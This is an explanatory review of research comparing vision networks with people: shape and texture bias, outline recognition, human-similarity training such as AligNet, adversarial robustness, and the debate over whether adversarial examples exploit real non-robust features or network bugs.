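The measured preference for shape or texture also depends on which answers are permitted. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" is not on the list, the experiment records "cat". Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the correct shape for an average of 4% of the cue-conflict images and the correct texture for 21% when all of their categories were available. With a restricted list, the same networks averaged 20% and 30% on the same images. Shape answers therefore made up about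 16% of the answers that matched either cue when all categories were available, and 40% when the list was restricted.

Other researchers had already moved away from the ratio. According to Kim and colleagues, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests sensitivity to overall shape on pictures with little usable texture. Kim and colleagues' own replacement has 6,000 pictures that each present either a shape or a texture as purely as possible. Ten of the categories, such as "hourglass", are easy to recognise by shape, and another ten, such as "brain coral", by texture. For each picture, a model scores 1 if the correct label is its first choice among all its categories, 1/2 if it is the second, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. Its average score on the shape pictures is its sensitivity to shape, and likewise for texture. People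 agreed much more about these pictures, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to the two cues, whereas its texture preference on the cue-conflict images was 0.77. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the older test exaggerates the role of texture. But to get 0.49, the team compared how well the network used each cue when tested separately. A network can be equally good at recognising shapes and textures and still favour texture when they conflict, so both numbers could be correct.

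Networks and people can have similar ratios of shape to texture answers but very different accuracy. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, used cue-conflict images made from computer models of objects. In the version that showed only an object's outer contour, with no shading, five leading networks answered correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. People were right in 87% of trials when told to go by shape and in 56% when told to go by texture. Shape's share, calculated from these figures, is 56% for the networks and 61% for people, although the human figure is not a true shape bias because people were told which cue to use and the networks were not. That difference in the task cannot explain the networks' lower accuracy. Even if we count a network's answer as correct when it matches either cue,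 the networks were right only 61% of the time, well below people's 87% for shape alone.

### Recognising an object by its outline

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found that trained networks could classify some silhouettes but could not classify outline drawings or glass figurines. They proposed that the networks had access to local features of shape, such as a particular corner or curve, but not to how these fit together. The results of Burgert and colleagues for the standard ResNet-50 fit this proposal better than they fit the claim about texture.

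*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well 50 people and more than a thousand models could piece together objects from disconnected fragments of their outlines. People stayed highly accurate even when the outlines were badly broken up. Most of the models performed close to chance.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks of many designs. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, describes how the team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur with no outline. A third group was filled with many small objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

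No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and people did better than the networks whenever the silhouette was the only cue. Models trained on both pictures and text had more human-like accuracy overall, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only cue. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer* (2026) reports a comment to the press that current models are not fully human-like, even though they learned from huge numbers of photographs taken by people. The press accounts do not give the size of the gap between people and networks.

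In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the objects easily, but most of the models failed. Their answers for cats and butterflies included "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" and "nematode". This is less clear evidence about the models' ability than the plain silhouettes are, because a patch of small crosses looks rather like chain mail. The picture therefore has two reasonable answers, and a model that answers with the texture may still be able to use the outline. A black silhouette has no competing texture.

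The silhouette results conflict less than they appear to with the shape biases of 87% and 99% that the largest models achieved, because "shape" in a cue-conflict image includes the contours inside an object as well as its outline. Kim and colleagues found that the categories that networks recognised best by shape in these images were largely the ones they recognised best from edges, and that silhouettes did not show the same relation. A model could therefore classify nearly every cue-conflict image by shape while relying on local edges, and still do badly on silhouettes.

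CLIP's close match to people in the suppression experiment is compatible with the silhouette results for a similar reason. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the photographs were in nine shuffled pieces, so they hardly needed the overall shape either. An ordinary photograph contains enough other information to identify the object. Testing whether an observer can use the outline requires a picture without that information, such as a silhouette.

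The experiments support a narrower claim than the original one. Older networks with standard ImageNet training favour texture in cue-conflict images, though these images probably exaggerate the preference, and the same networks also rely heavily on local shape. Different training can change both the preference for texture and the reliance on local shape. There is stronger evidence for a difference in ability, because people have repeatedly been better than most or all of the networks tested at recognising an object from its outline alone.

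## Whether human-likeness and good generalisation go together

Most networks misclassify outlines that people recognise easily, and for years they were also worse than people at classifying noisy or blurred images. These failures might suggest that making a classifier more like a person would help it generalise, and that making it robust to altered images would make it more like a person. Comparing existing models can't settle either claim, because something else, such as a larger training set, may make a model both more accurate and more human-like. Experiments that change one property and then measure the other give stronger evidence.

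### Teaching models which things are alike

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained existing networks on similarity judgements modelled on people's, then tested whether the networks generalised better. Before a network answers, it turns the image into a list of numbers called a representation. Two images count as similar if their lists are close. Representational alignment is the degree to which a model and people agree on how similar images are.

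One way to measure how similar people find different images is to show them three and ask for the odd one out. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025). Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on features such as background colour and texture. For similar reasons, one ordinary ImageNet classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits.

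The human judgements came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers that 12,340 people gave about pictures of 1,854 objects. The set of pictures is very small, and according to Lampinen and Greff, large networks trained directly on the answers quickly overfit and lose many of their earlier skills. The team therefore used the answers to build a "teacher", a model that could produce judgements of new pictures in people's place.

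The teacher was SigLIP, a model trained on images and text much as CLIP was. The researchers left its weights alone and learned only a simple transformation of its representations:

*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*,

where *x* is the original list of numbers, *W* is a grid of weights and *b* is a list of constants. The similarity *S* of two pictures is the dot product of their transformed lists, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For pictures *i*, *j* and *k*, the softmax formula then gives

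P(*i* and *j* are the most alike) = exp(*S*(*i*,*j*)) / [exp(*S*(*i*,*j*)) + exp(*S*(*i*,*k*)) + exp(*S*(*j*,*k*))].

Suppose the similarities are 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish. The teacher would pick the starfish as the odd one out with probability 0.67, the cat with 0.24 and the fox with 0.09.

The researchers adjusted *W* and *b* until these probabilities fitted the human ones. They estimated the human probabilities with a separate statistical model, because a single answer doesn't show how divided people would be over a trio. A penalty kept *W* close to a plain rescaling, so that the teacher kept most of what it had already learned. Its agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, where guessing would give 33.3% and the human ceiling is 66.7%.

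Next, the team ran ImageNet's training images through the teacher and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar pictures. They drew ten million trios, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's three probabilities for each trio. They call the result AligNet.

The last step was to train other networks, the "students", on AligNet. The students included ordinary ImageNet classifiers, a captioning model called CapPa, and DINOv2, which had learned from pictures without labels. Training reduced the difference between the teacher's probabilities *p* and the student's probabilities *q*, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

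divergence = sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*) over the three pairs.

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Another penalty discouraged the student's weights from moving far from their starting values.

### What the training changed

The trained students agreed with people much more often than the original networks did. For a new test called Levels, the team collected odd-one-out answers from 473 people. On trios from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority answer 35% to 57% of the time, and the students 66% to 69%. Individual people matched the majority of the others 61.9% of the time, less often than the students did. Two general-purpose language models that accept pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better original networks or slightly better, but much worse than the students.

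The human judgements may not account for all of the improvement, since the students also learned from a large and capable teacher. In an earlier version of the paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) reported a control in which students copied the teacher as it was before being fitted to human judgements. The table shows percentage agreement with people for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet (ViT-B) and for DINOv2.

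| Network and test | Original | Copying the unfitted teacher | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, THINGS | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
| ViT-B, broad categories in Levels | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| DINOv2, THINGS | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| DINOv2, broad categories in Levels | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |

For ViT-B, at least half of the improvement came from copying a better model. For DINOv2, copying alone made agreement worse, so the improvement must have come from the human judgements. The benefit also varied by kind of object. For pictures of fruits, furniture and vegetables, the full method seemed to do no better than the alternatives at predicting people's similarity ratings. The researchers suspect that THINGS contains too few such objects.

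To measure generalisation, the team froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its representations, before and after the AligNet training.

| Test | What makes it hard | Result after AligNet training |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot classification, ten collections | only one labelled example per category | better in 32 of 40 combinations of model and collection, slightly worse in 8 |
| BREEDS, four collections | training and test pictures show different subtypes of a category | better for every model on every collection |
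| ImageNet-A | photographs that networks tend to misclassify | better for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points |

Some of the improvements were large. DINOv2's one-shot accuracy on a collection of pet photographs rose 2.7-fold, and ViT-B's accuracy on one BREEDS collection more than doubled. CapPa's 9.5-point gain on ImageNet-A was a 1.6-fold increase, which implies that its accuracy rose from about 16% to 25%. It therefore still got most of these photographs wrong, although the researchers describe the improvements as comparable to those from leading methods designed for robustness.

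This is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of different models, because each network served as its own baseline. It shows that the procedure as a whole helped. To attribute the improvement to the human judgements in particular, we would want the full method to beat the copying control on these tests too, since a student could generalise better simply because its teacher did.

The tests also favour human-like representations to some extent, because people defined their categories. In a BREEDS test, a classifier might learn "dog" from terriers and then have to recognise spaniels. A network that represents all dogs as similar, as people do, will do better. This advantage is useful for sorting pictures into everyday categories, but it is weaker evidence that human-likeness helps with tasks whose correct answers don't follow everyday similarity, such as detecting a disease that looks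 much like a harmless condition.

### Human-like in one way but not in another

Three earlier methods of making networks more human-like had mixed results when other researchers tested them on a new task. Thomas Fel, Drew Linsley and colleagues developed one of them, Harmonization, in response to a trade-off they reported in 2022. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they had come to rely on parts of a picture that were less like the parts people relied on. Harmonization keeps the usual training on labels and adds an objective that rewards the network for relying on the regions people found important. The resulting networks were both more accurate on ImageNet and more human-like in this respect, so the trade-off was not inevitable.

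*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such training also helps to predict how people learn. In one task, 91 people gave pictured objects as gifts to one of two dinosaurs with opposite tastes. Each person saw 120 different pictures and found out after each choice whether it was right. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In a second task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures, trying to collect as much reward as possible.

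For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a simple linear model on the network's representations of the pictures a person had seen so far. They then used the linear model's estimates for the next pictures to predict that person's choices. The CLIP models gave the best predictions in both tasks.

Harmonization and DreamSim, a method based on human judgements of similarity between synthetic images, both made networks worse at the tasks and at predicting people's choices. The third method, gLocal, was a forerunner of AligNet and also used the THINGS answers. It improved predictions of people's choices for two of seven networks and accuracy on the tasks for five of the seven. At least three networks therefore got better at the tasks without getting better at predicting people's choices.

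These results don't directly contradict the AligNet experiment, because Demircan and colleagues tested AligNet's forerunner, gLocal, and mainly on predicting people's behaviour rather than on standard image classification. But gLocal had an advantage in these tasks, which used THINGS pictures and rules derived from THINGS judgements, and it still helped only two networks predict people's behaviour.

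Human-likeness also seems to be more than one property. The more a network relied on the same regions of a picture as people do, the worse it tended to be at predicting people's choices in the learning tasks (a correlation of −0.43). A network may use the right part of a photograph of a spoon and still not represent the spoon as metallic. Harmonization may have made networks rely on more human-like regions while making them worse at predicting people's choices.

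Learning from text may make a network both more capable and more human-like, without either improvement causing the other. The successful CLIP models learned from text, but they also had the largest training sets, and networks predicted people better when they were larger or trained on more images. To separate the effect of text from that of training-set size, Demircan and colleagues compared networks that other researchers had trained on the same set of about 15 million pictures. Networks that learned by matching pictures to text did better at the tasks and predicted people better than networks that learned from pictures alone. Networks that combined the two methods did best on both measures. The researchers note that even this comparison is not quite fair, because a picture with a caption contains more information than a picture without one.

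### Shape bias and other human-like traits

The idea that human-like traits improve generalisation comes largely from experiments on shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on repainted photographs and found that it was more accurate on most kinds of distorted picture. They suggested that its higher shape bias was responsible, but the repainting also exposed the network to a huge variety of colours and surfaces, which alone might have improved its accuracy.

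In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) looked for such relationships among 48 networks. All had the same ResNet-50 design and were trained only on ImageNet pictures, but by different methods, so neither design nor extra data can explain any difference between them. Gavrikov and Keuper measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on corrupted or unusually difficult ones, on renditions such as sketches, and on pictures altered to fool the network.

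Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on pictures like those in a network's training set, with no significant exceptions. The best network on ImageNet-A had a shape bias of only 17%, far below the human level. Shape bias was more useful for sketches and other renditions, which makes sense because they lack the textures of photographs. Among networks trained to resist deliberate alterations, those with a shape bias of about 50% did best both on renditions and against such alterations.

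Some other traits showed the same pattern. A photograph filtered to keep only its finest detail looks much like noise to people. The networks that could classify some of these filtered pictures tended to generalise better on everything except deliberately altered images. But even the best of them recognised only about 9% of the filtered pictures, and the benefit levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point.

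A third trait is the range of detail, from coarse to fine, that an observer uses to recognise objects. People use a narrow range and networks use a wider one. Networks with narrower, more human-like ranges did tend to generalise better, but there were many exceptions, and the pattern again did not hold for deliberately altered images. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of these traits explains generalisation as a whole.

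These results are still correlations. The training methods differed in many ways, and one that raises shape bias may lower ordinary accuracy for some other reason. The study gives little support to the idea that more shape bias is generally better, but it does not prove that shape bias does harm. It also does not conflict with the AligNet results, because shape bias is different from how a network arranges objects by similarity.

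Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, changed the training data instead. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories, then trained new copies, adding pictures altered in a different way for each copy. The 39 alterations included blur, rotation, fake weather and changes of brightness. They tested every copy on the 17 collections of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used in 2021.

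Copies with more shape bias usually did better on changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, but worse on noise and blur. Darkening the pictures helped most overall, apparently because most ImageNet photographs have similar lighting. Stretching parts of the picture raised accuracy on ordinary images from 89.1% to 94.9% and average accuracy on the altered collections from 38.9% to 43.0%, so both can improve together. Golpayegani and colleagues advise aiming for robustness directly instead of hoping that shape bias will produce it.

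That is sensible advice for someone building a classifier. But the experiment has a weakness as a test of whether shape bias causes robustness, because no alteration changes shape bias alone. Darkening a picture, for instance, also teaches the network about poor light. The results on noise and blur do refute the claim that raising shape bias reliably raises robustness, however shape bias is raised.

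### Whether robust classifiers become human-like

The opposite claim is that a classifier that ignores the changes people ignore will also see images as people do. The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. For each training picture, an algorithm searches for the tiny change that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns to label the changed picture correctly.

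Adversarial training seems to bring networks closer to people in some respects. In 2020, Tal Golan and colleagues created images on which an adversarially trained network disagreed with an ordinary one, and people's judgements tended to match those of the adversarially trained network. The images came from small, simple collections, including CIFAR-10.

Model metamers provide another test. Two images are metamers for a model if they look different but produce the same activity at some stage inside it. Researchers can make one by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the activity matches what, say, a photograph of a dog produces. If the model ignores only what people ignore, people should see a dog in the new image. Jenelle Feather and colleagues found in 2023 that when people could not recognise one model's metamers, other models usually could not either. Much of what a model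 ignores is therefore specific to that model, and comparing it with people only on images made for other models can miss this.

*MAME*, a 2026 study that used people's responses to guide the search for metamers, found that people and models were well aligned on higher-level features but not on the low-level features that a network computes first. One possible reason is that the first filters in ResNet-50 cover only 7 by 7 pixels and miss gradual changes across the picture.

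Reznik and three colleagues tested four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, on full-size images. For each pair of classifiers, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until the two confidently gave different answers, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". Using a generator instead of changing pixels directly kept the images recognisable enough for people to classify.

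The team used eight categories, which gives 56 ways to assign different answers to two classifiers. With six pairs of classifiers and three images per assignment, this made 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. They ran the search at least eight times per assignment and kept the images on which the classifiers disagreed most strongly. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' answers, with ten people judging each image.

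Each of the four classifiers agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The other participants' majority answer matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when people said they were certain, the classifiers agreed with them only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

The first of these figures sounds worse than it is. People had only two options, and the two classifiers had picked different ones, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The average over the four classifiers therefore had to be 50%, however human-like they were. Two classifiers that agreed with people on 99% of ordinary photographs would still average 50% on images chosen because the classifiers disagreed, since choosing images this way selects each classifier's rare failures and leaves out its successes.

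However, the individual classifiers' scores could vary. Reznik's team simulated a case in which one of the four matched people's choices as well as possible. That classifier would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, leaving the other three with an average of about 38%. We can tell from the actual scores that none of the four was much closer to people than the others, but not how close the four were as a group.

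Agreement on images made for other classifiers is a better guide to that. Each of the four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images designed to divide two of the others. The 17 further robust classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, 14 points less than two people agreed with each other. These 17 played no part in making the images, so the design of the images did not guarantee the gap, which is also too large to be due to chance. The gap may still be larger than it would be on ordinary pictures, because the search selected images that divide robust classifiers, and the 17 had learned in a similar way to the original four. On these images, two of the 17 agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time on average.

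Among the 17 classifiers, those that were better at resisting deliberate changes did not agree significantly more with people, and neither did larger or more accurate ones. This is only weak evidence that no relationship exists, because a moderate one could easily go undetected with so few classifiers. The experiment also didn't include otherwise identical classifiers without adversarial training, so we can't tell whether that training made the classifiers more human-like, only that it did not make them fully so.

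Adversarial training might fall short because, for these classifiers, it covered changes of at most 4 steps on the usual 255-step scale for each colour value. It keeps the answer stable very close to each training photograph but doesn't determine where the answer should change from "lion" to "golden retriever" farther away. People had consistent opinions about many of those more distant images, but nothing in the classifiers' training would lead them to the same boundary.

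One proposed remedy is to teach the classifier what the images in each category look like, as well as which label to give. In Golan and colleagues' 2020 experiments, classifiers trained this way, and hybrids that combined this with ordinary training, predicted people's answers better than the ordinary classifiers did. Reznik's team considers this promising, but whether it produces more human-like boundaries between ImageNet's categories is untested.

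## Predictive features that people cannot see

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore tiny changes that people also ignore, but it usually makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard ResNet-50, which scored 76.2% on ImageNet's validation images, with adversarially trained versions. Three of these scored 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8%, with accuracy falling as the training guarded against larger changes. One explanation is that adversarial training removes patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people. If so, limiting a classifier to what people can see would discard useful information. This is the most serious challenge to the human standard, because it suggests that some of the classifier's strangest behaviour comes from using predictive patterns that people miss.

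### How to make an adversarial example

In the best-known adversarial example, researchers added noise to a photograph of a panda. The noise was too faint for people to notice, but a network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

The usual method is projected gradient descent. A program starts with an image and a target category, such as "gibbon". It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's score for the target, shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this many times. Whenever the total change exceeds a fixed limit ε, the program reduces it to fit. A limit of 8/255, for instance, means that no colour value can change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Another common limit applies to the overall size of the change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change.

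Many adversarial examples made for one network also fool networks with other designs and training sets, often into giving the same wrong answer. Researchers first expected each example to work only on the network it was made for, according to Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Their effect on other networks is hard to explain if adversarial examples exploit the accidental quirks of a single network.

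### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks share sensitivity to real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two categories, say *y* = +1 for "cow" and *y* = −1 for "dog", a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

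E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images drawn from the distribution. A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label after an opponent has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

E[lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) over all permitted δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ, including zero.

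Suppose a feature is +1 on half the photographs and −1 on the other half, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the permitted changes can move the feature's value by at most 0.1, its worst-case usefulness is 0.7 and the feature is robust. If they can move it by 1.5, its worst-case usefulness is −0.7, and the feature points to the wrong category on average.

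Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that correlates with the label. It does not favour a cow's outline over an equally predictive pattern that a tiny change to the image could reverse.

### Learning from seemingly wrong labels

To find out whether useful non-robust features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that looked mislabelled:

1. They trained a standard network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.
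2. They altered each training image slightly so that this network assigned it to a different, target category.
3. They labelled the altered image with the target category. A picture that people would still call a cat might now have the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then tested it on normal images with their normal labels.

The target category was random in one version of the experiment and depended on the original category in the other, where every cat, for example, became a "deer". The table gives accuracy on normal test images for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

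| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed target for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network was trained only on pictures whose labels a person would reject, yet it often labelled normal pictures correctly. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The last row is the most convincing, although its figures are the lowest. Altering an image towards "deer" might also slightly strengthen features that people can see, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses*. The new network could learn a little from these traces when the targets are random. But when the targets are fixed, the visible features all support the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would call normal cats "deer" and score close to zero.

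The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features will fool them all. When Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target images, the designs that learned best were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

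Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People choose which changes to an image should not matter, then consider a classifier broken if it responds to them. For a system trained only to predict labels, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other pattern that predicts equally well. If we want robust classifiers whose decisions people can understand, we have to build human preferences into the training.

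This is a strong argument against treating every adversarial example as a sign of faulty learning. But the formal definition limits changes to pixel values and doesn't mention people. That limit is only a rough substitute for what people notice, so a feature can fail the test and still be visible.

### The first replies

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He trained ten extra networks for the same task and searched for changes that fooled the original network without affecting these ten. In place of the usual error, the search minimised

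error of the original network on the target label + average error of the ten others on the true label.

He then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with the usual adversarial examples and with his own, using two kinds of limit on the changes to the images. "Transfer" is how often an adversarial example also made a newly trained network give the target answer. The last two columns show how a network trained on the altered images classified normal test images.

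| Limit and method | Transfer | Correct answer | Answer that fits the visible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour value, usual method | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each colour value, Nakkiran's method | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Overall size, usual method | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Overall size, Nakkiran's method | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples hardly ever transferred, and they taught the new network nothing useful about normal images. It simply learned to call cats "deer".

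In another experiment, he showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the images contain no fragile patterns worth learning. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could have withstood changes of up to 0.9 on his scale. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after one pass through the training images, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

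Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, then fixing the other faults in networks will not eliminate adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that networks trained on them learned nothing useful, as their explanation of transfer would predict. Both points are fair. Their further claim that networks can prefer non-robust features to visible ones seems less well supported, because in Nakkiran's first row the new network followed the visible features more often.

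Eric Wallace raised a different objection. The wrong labels came from a network trained on correct ones, so the new network might merely be copying what the old one had learned. The authors agreed that this happens but said that it supports their case, since the copied features could not have worked on normal photographs unless they were predictive.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in the simplest setting, a linear classifier that separates trucks from frogs. For a linear feature, the robustness formula becomes

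robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × fragility,

where fragility measures how far a small change can move the feature. None of the basic features that Goh examined was both useful and fragile, but he could build such features in two ways. One was to add together many fragile features, each nearly useless alone. The other was to mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust under the definition, although everything predictive in it is robust, so the definition includes features that it was not meant to include.

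Mixtures of this second type cannot explain the fixed-target result, because the alteration would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express, and Goh considered finding a better definition an open problem.

### Revisions to the account

Sorting adversarial examples by type is one way to reconcile the two sides. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment on CIFAR-10 and got similar results, with accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. They then measured how strongly four other networks of the same design reacted to each adversarial example. If the four reacted about as strongly as they would to a real change of category, the alteration had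 probably changed a feature of the data. If they hardly reacted, it had probably exploited a flaw in one network, which the researchers call a bug.

When changes to the image were limited to 1/255, 64% of the successful adversarial examples had less than a tenth of the effect on other networks that a real change had. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small changes therefore often exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly alter features. The bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the adversarial examples designed not to transfer were classified correctly again, whereas 95% of the ordinary ones kept the target label.

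Crawford and colleagues also repeated a companion experiment from 2019, in which Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set meant to contain only robust features. In the original experiment, a network trained on this set in the ordinary way resisted some attacks. In the new one, such a network got 42% of images right under attack at 3/255, but only 2% at 8/255, compared with 62% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the attacks at 8/255 used features that the other networks shared. The network had apparently found non-robust features again in images that were supposed to have none.

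This may be because the two kinds of feature overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggested that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On this view, people can see the whiskers but would not give some tiny detail of them as much weight as the network does.

Another proposal concerns how networks store information. Inside a network, a feature corresponds to a direction in a space of limited dimension, and a network often has more features than dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the strength with which a network reads feature *j* as

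*a*(*j*) + sum over other features *i* of *a*(*i*) × overlap of *i* and *j*,

where *a* is how active a feature is. The sum is usually small because few features are active at once. But suppose that 20 unrelated features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.3 adds 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6 to "dog" without adding anything that looks like a dog.

In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best attack from these overlaps, and a search program found almost identical attacks. Transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though vulnerability can also have other causes.

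Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In their small networks, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For a full-sized ResNet-18, they had only indirect evidence of that reduction, because nobody can measure superposition directly in such a network. They also could not adjust it there, so they could not test whether more superposition makes a full-sized network more vulnerable. They explain the mislabelled-image experiment by saying that adversarial changes activate combinations of useful features that interfere with each other. They did not test this explanation, and this result is the hardest for superposition to explain, because a newly trained network has to learn something about real deer from those changes.

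Features that help on average can also mislead. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one of the adversarially trained versions on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true of 4.3%. The researchers attribute the standard network's errors on that 4.3% to "natural jammers", non-robust patterns that point to the wrong category. When they filtered out the finest detail from these photographs, the standard network got 31.8% of them right.

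However, some of that recovery would happen whatever the cause. The researchers had selected photographs that the standard network got wrong, so any change in its answers could only improve its score on them. Two ordinary networks would also disagree about some photographs. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the jammed group, but about as many others replaced them. We would expect this if many of these photographs were close to the border between two categories.

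### Real properties or artefacts

Buckner argues that if features that people cannot see do predict labels on new photographs, Goodman's question about which patterns to project onto new cases becomes a practical one. Buckner adds that Quine's appeal to an evolved sense of similarity does not justify relying on these features, since people do not perceive them, but does not rule them out either, because Quine expected mature sciences to stop relying on that sense.

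Some of the features may be real properties that only non-human perception can detect. Many animals have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and they can see contrasts that exist in a bird's plumage but are invisible to us.

Other predictive features may be artefacts, systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Lens flare, for example, reliably indicates a bright light shining towards the camera, so a classifier could use it to predict "sunny" and usually be right. But the glowing discs do not exist in the scene itself. People who know how flare arises can use it as evidence about the light, but others may mistake it for an object.

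We therefore cannot tell which kind of feature we have from predictive success alone. Whether an artefact is a nuisance may also depend on our purpose. When engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots beside the jump. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help to locate the beat, but it would give the wrong voltage to someone calibrating a pacemaker.

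One possible test is to look for the same feature with several independent methods, as sociologists do when no single method is fully reliable. Li, Wang and colleagues did something close to this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), although they aimed to test the 2019 account. They built CIFAR-10 training sets that contained either robust or non-robust features, then trained networks on them by four methods. One method used labels, and the other three learned from the images alone, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing noise. Every method kept at least 79% of its normal-image accuracy when trained on robust features, but the worst method kept only 31% when trained on non-robust ones.

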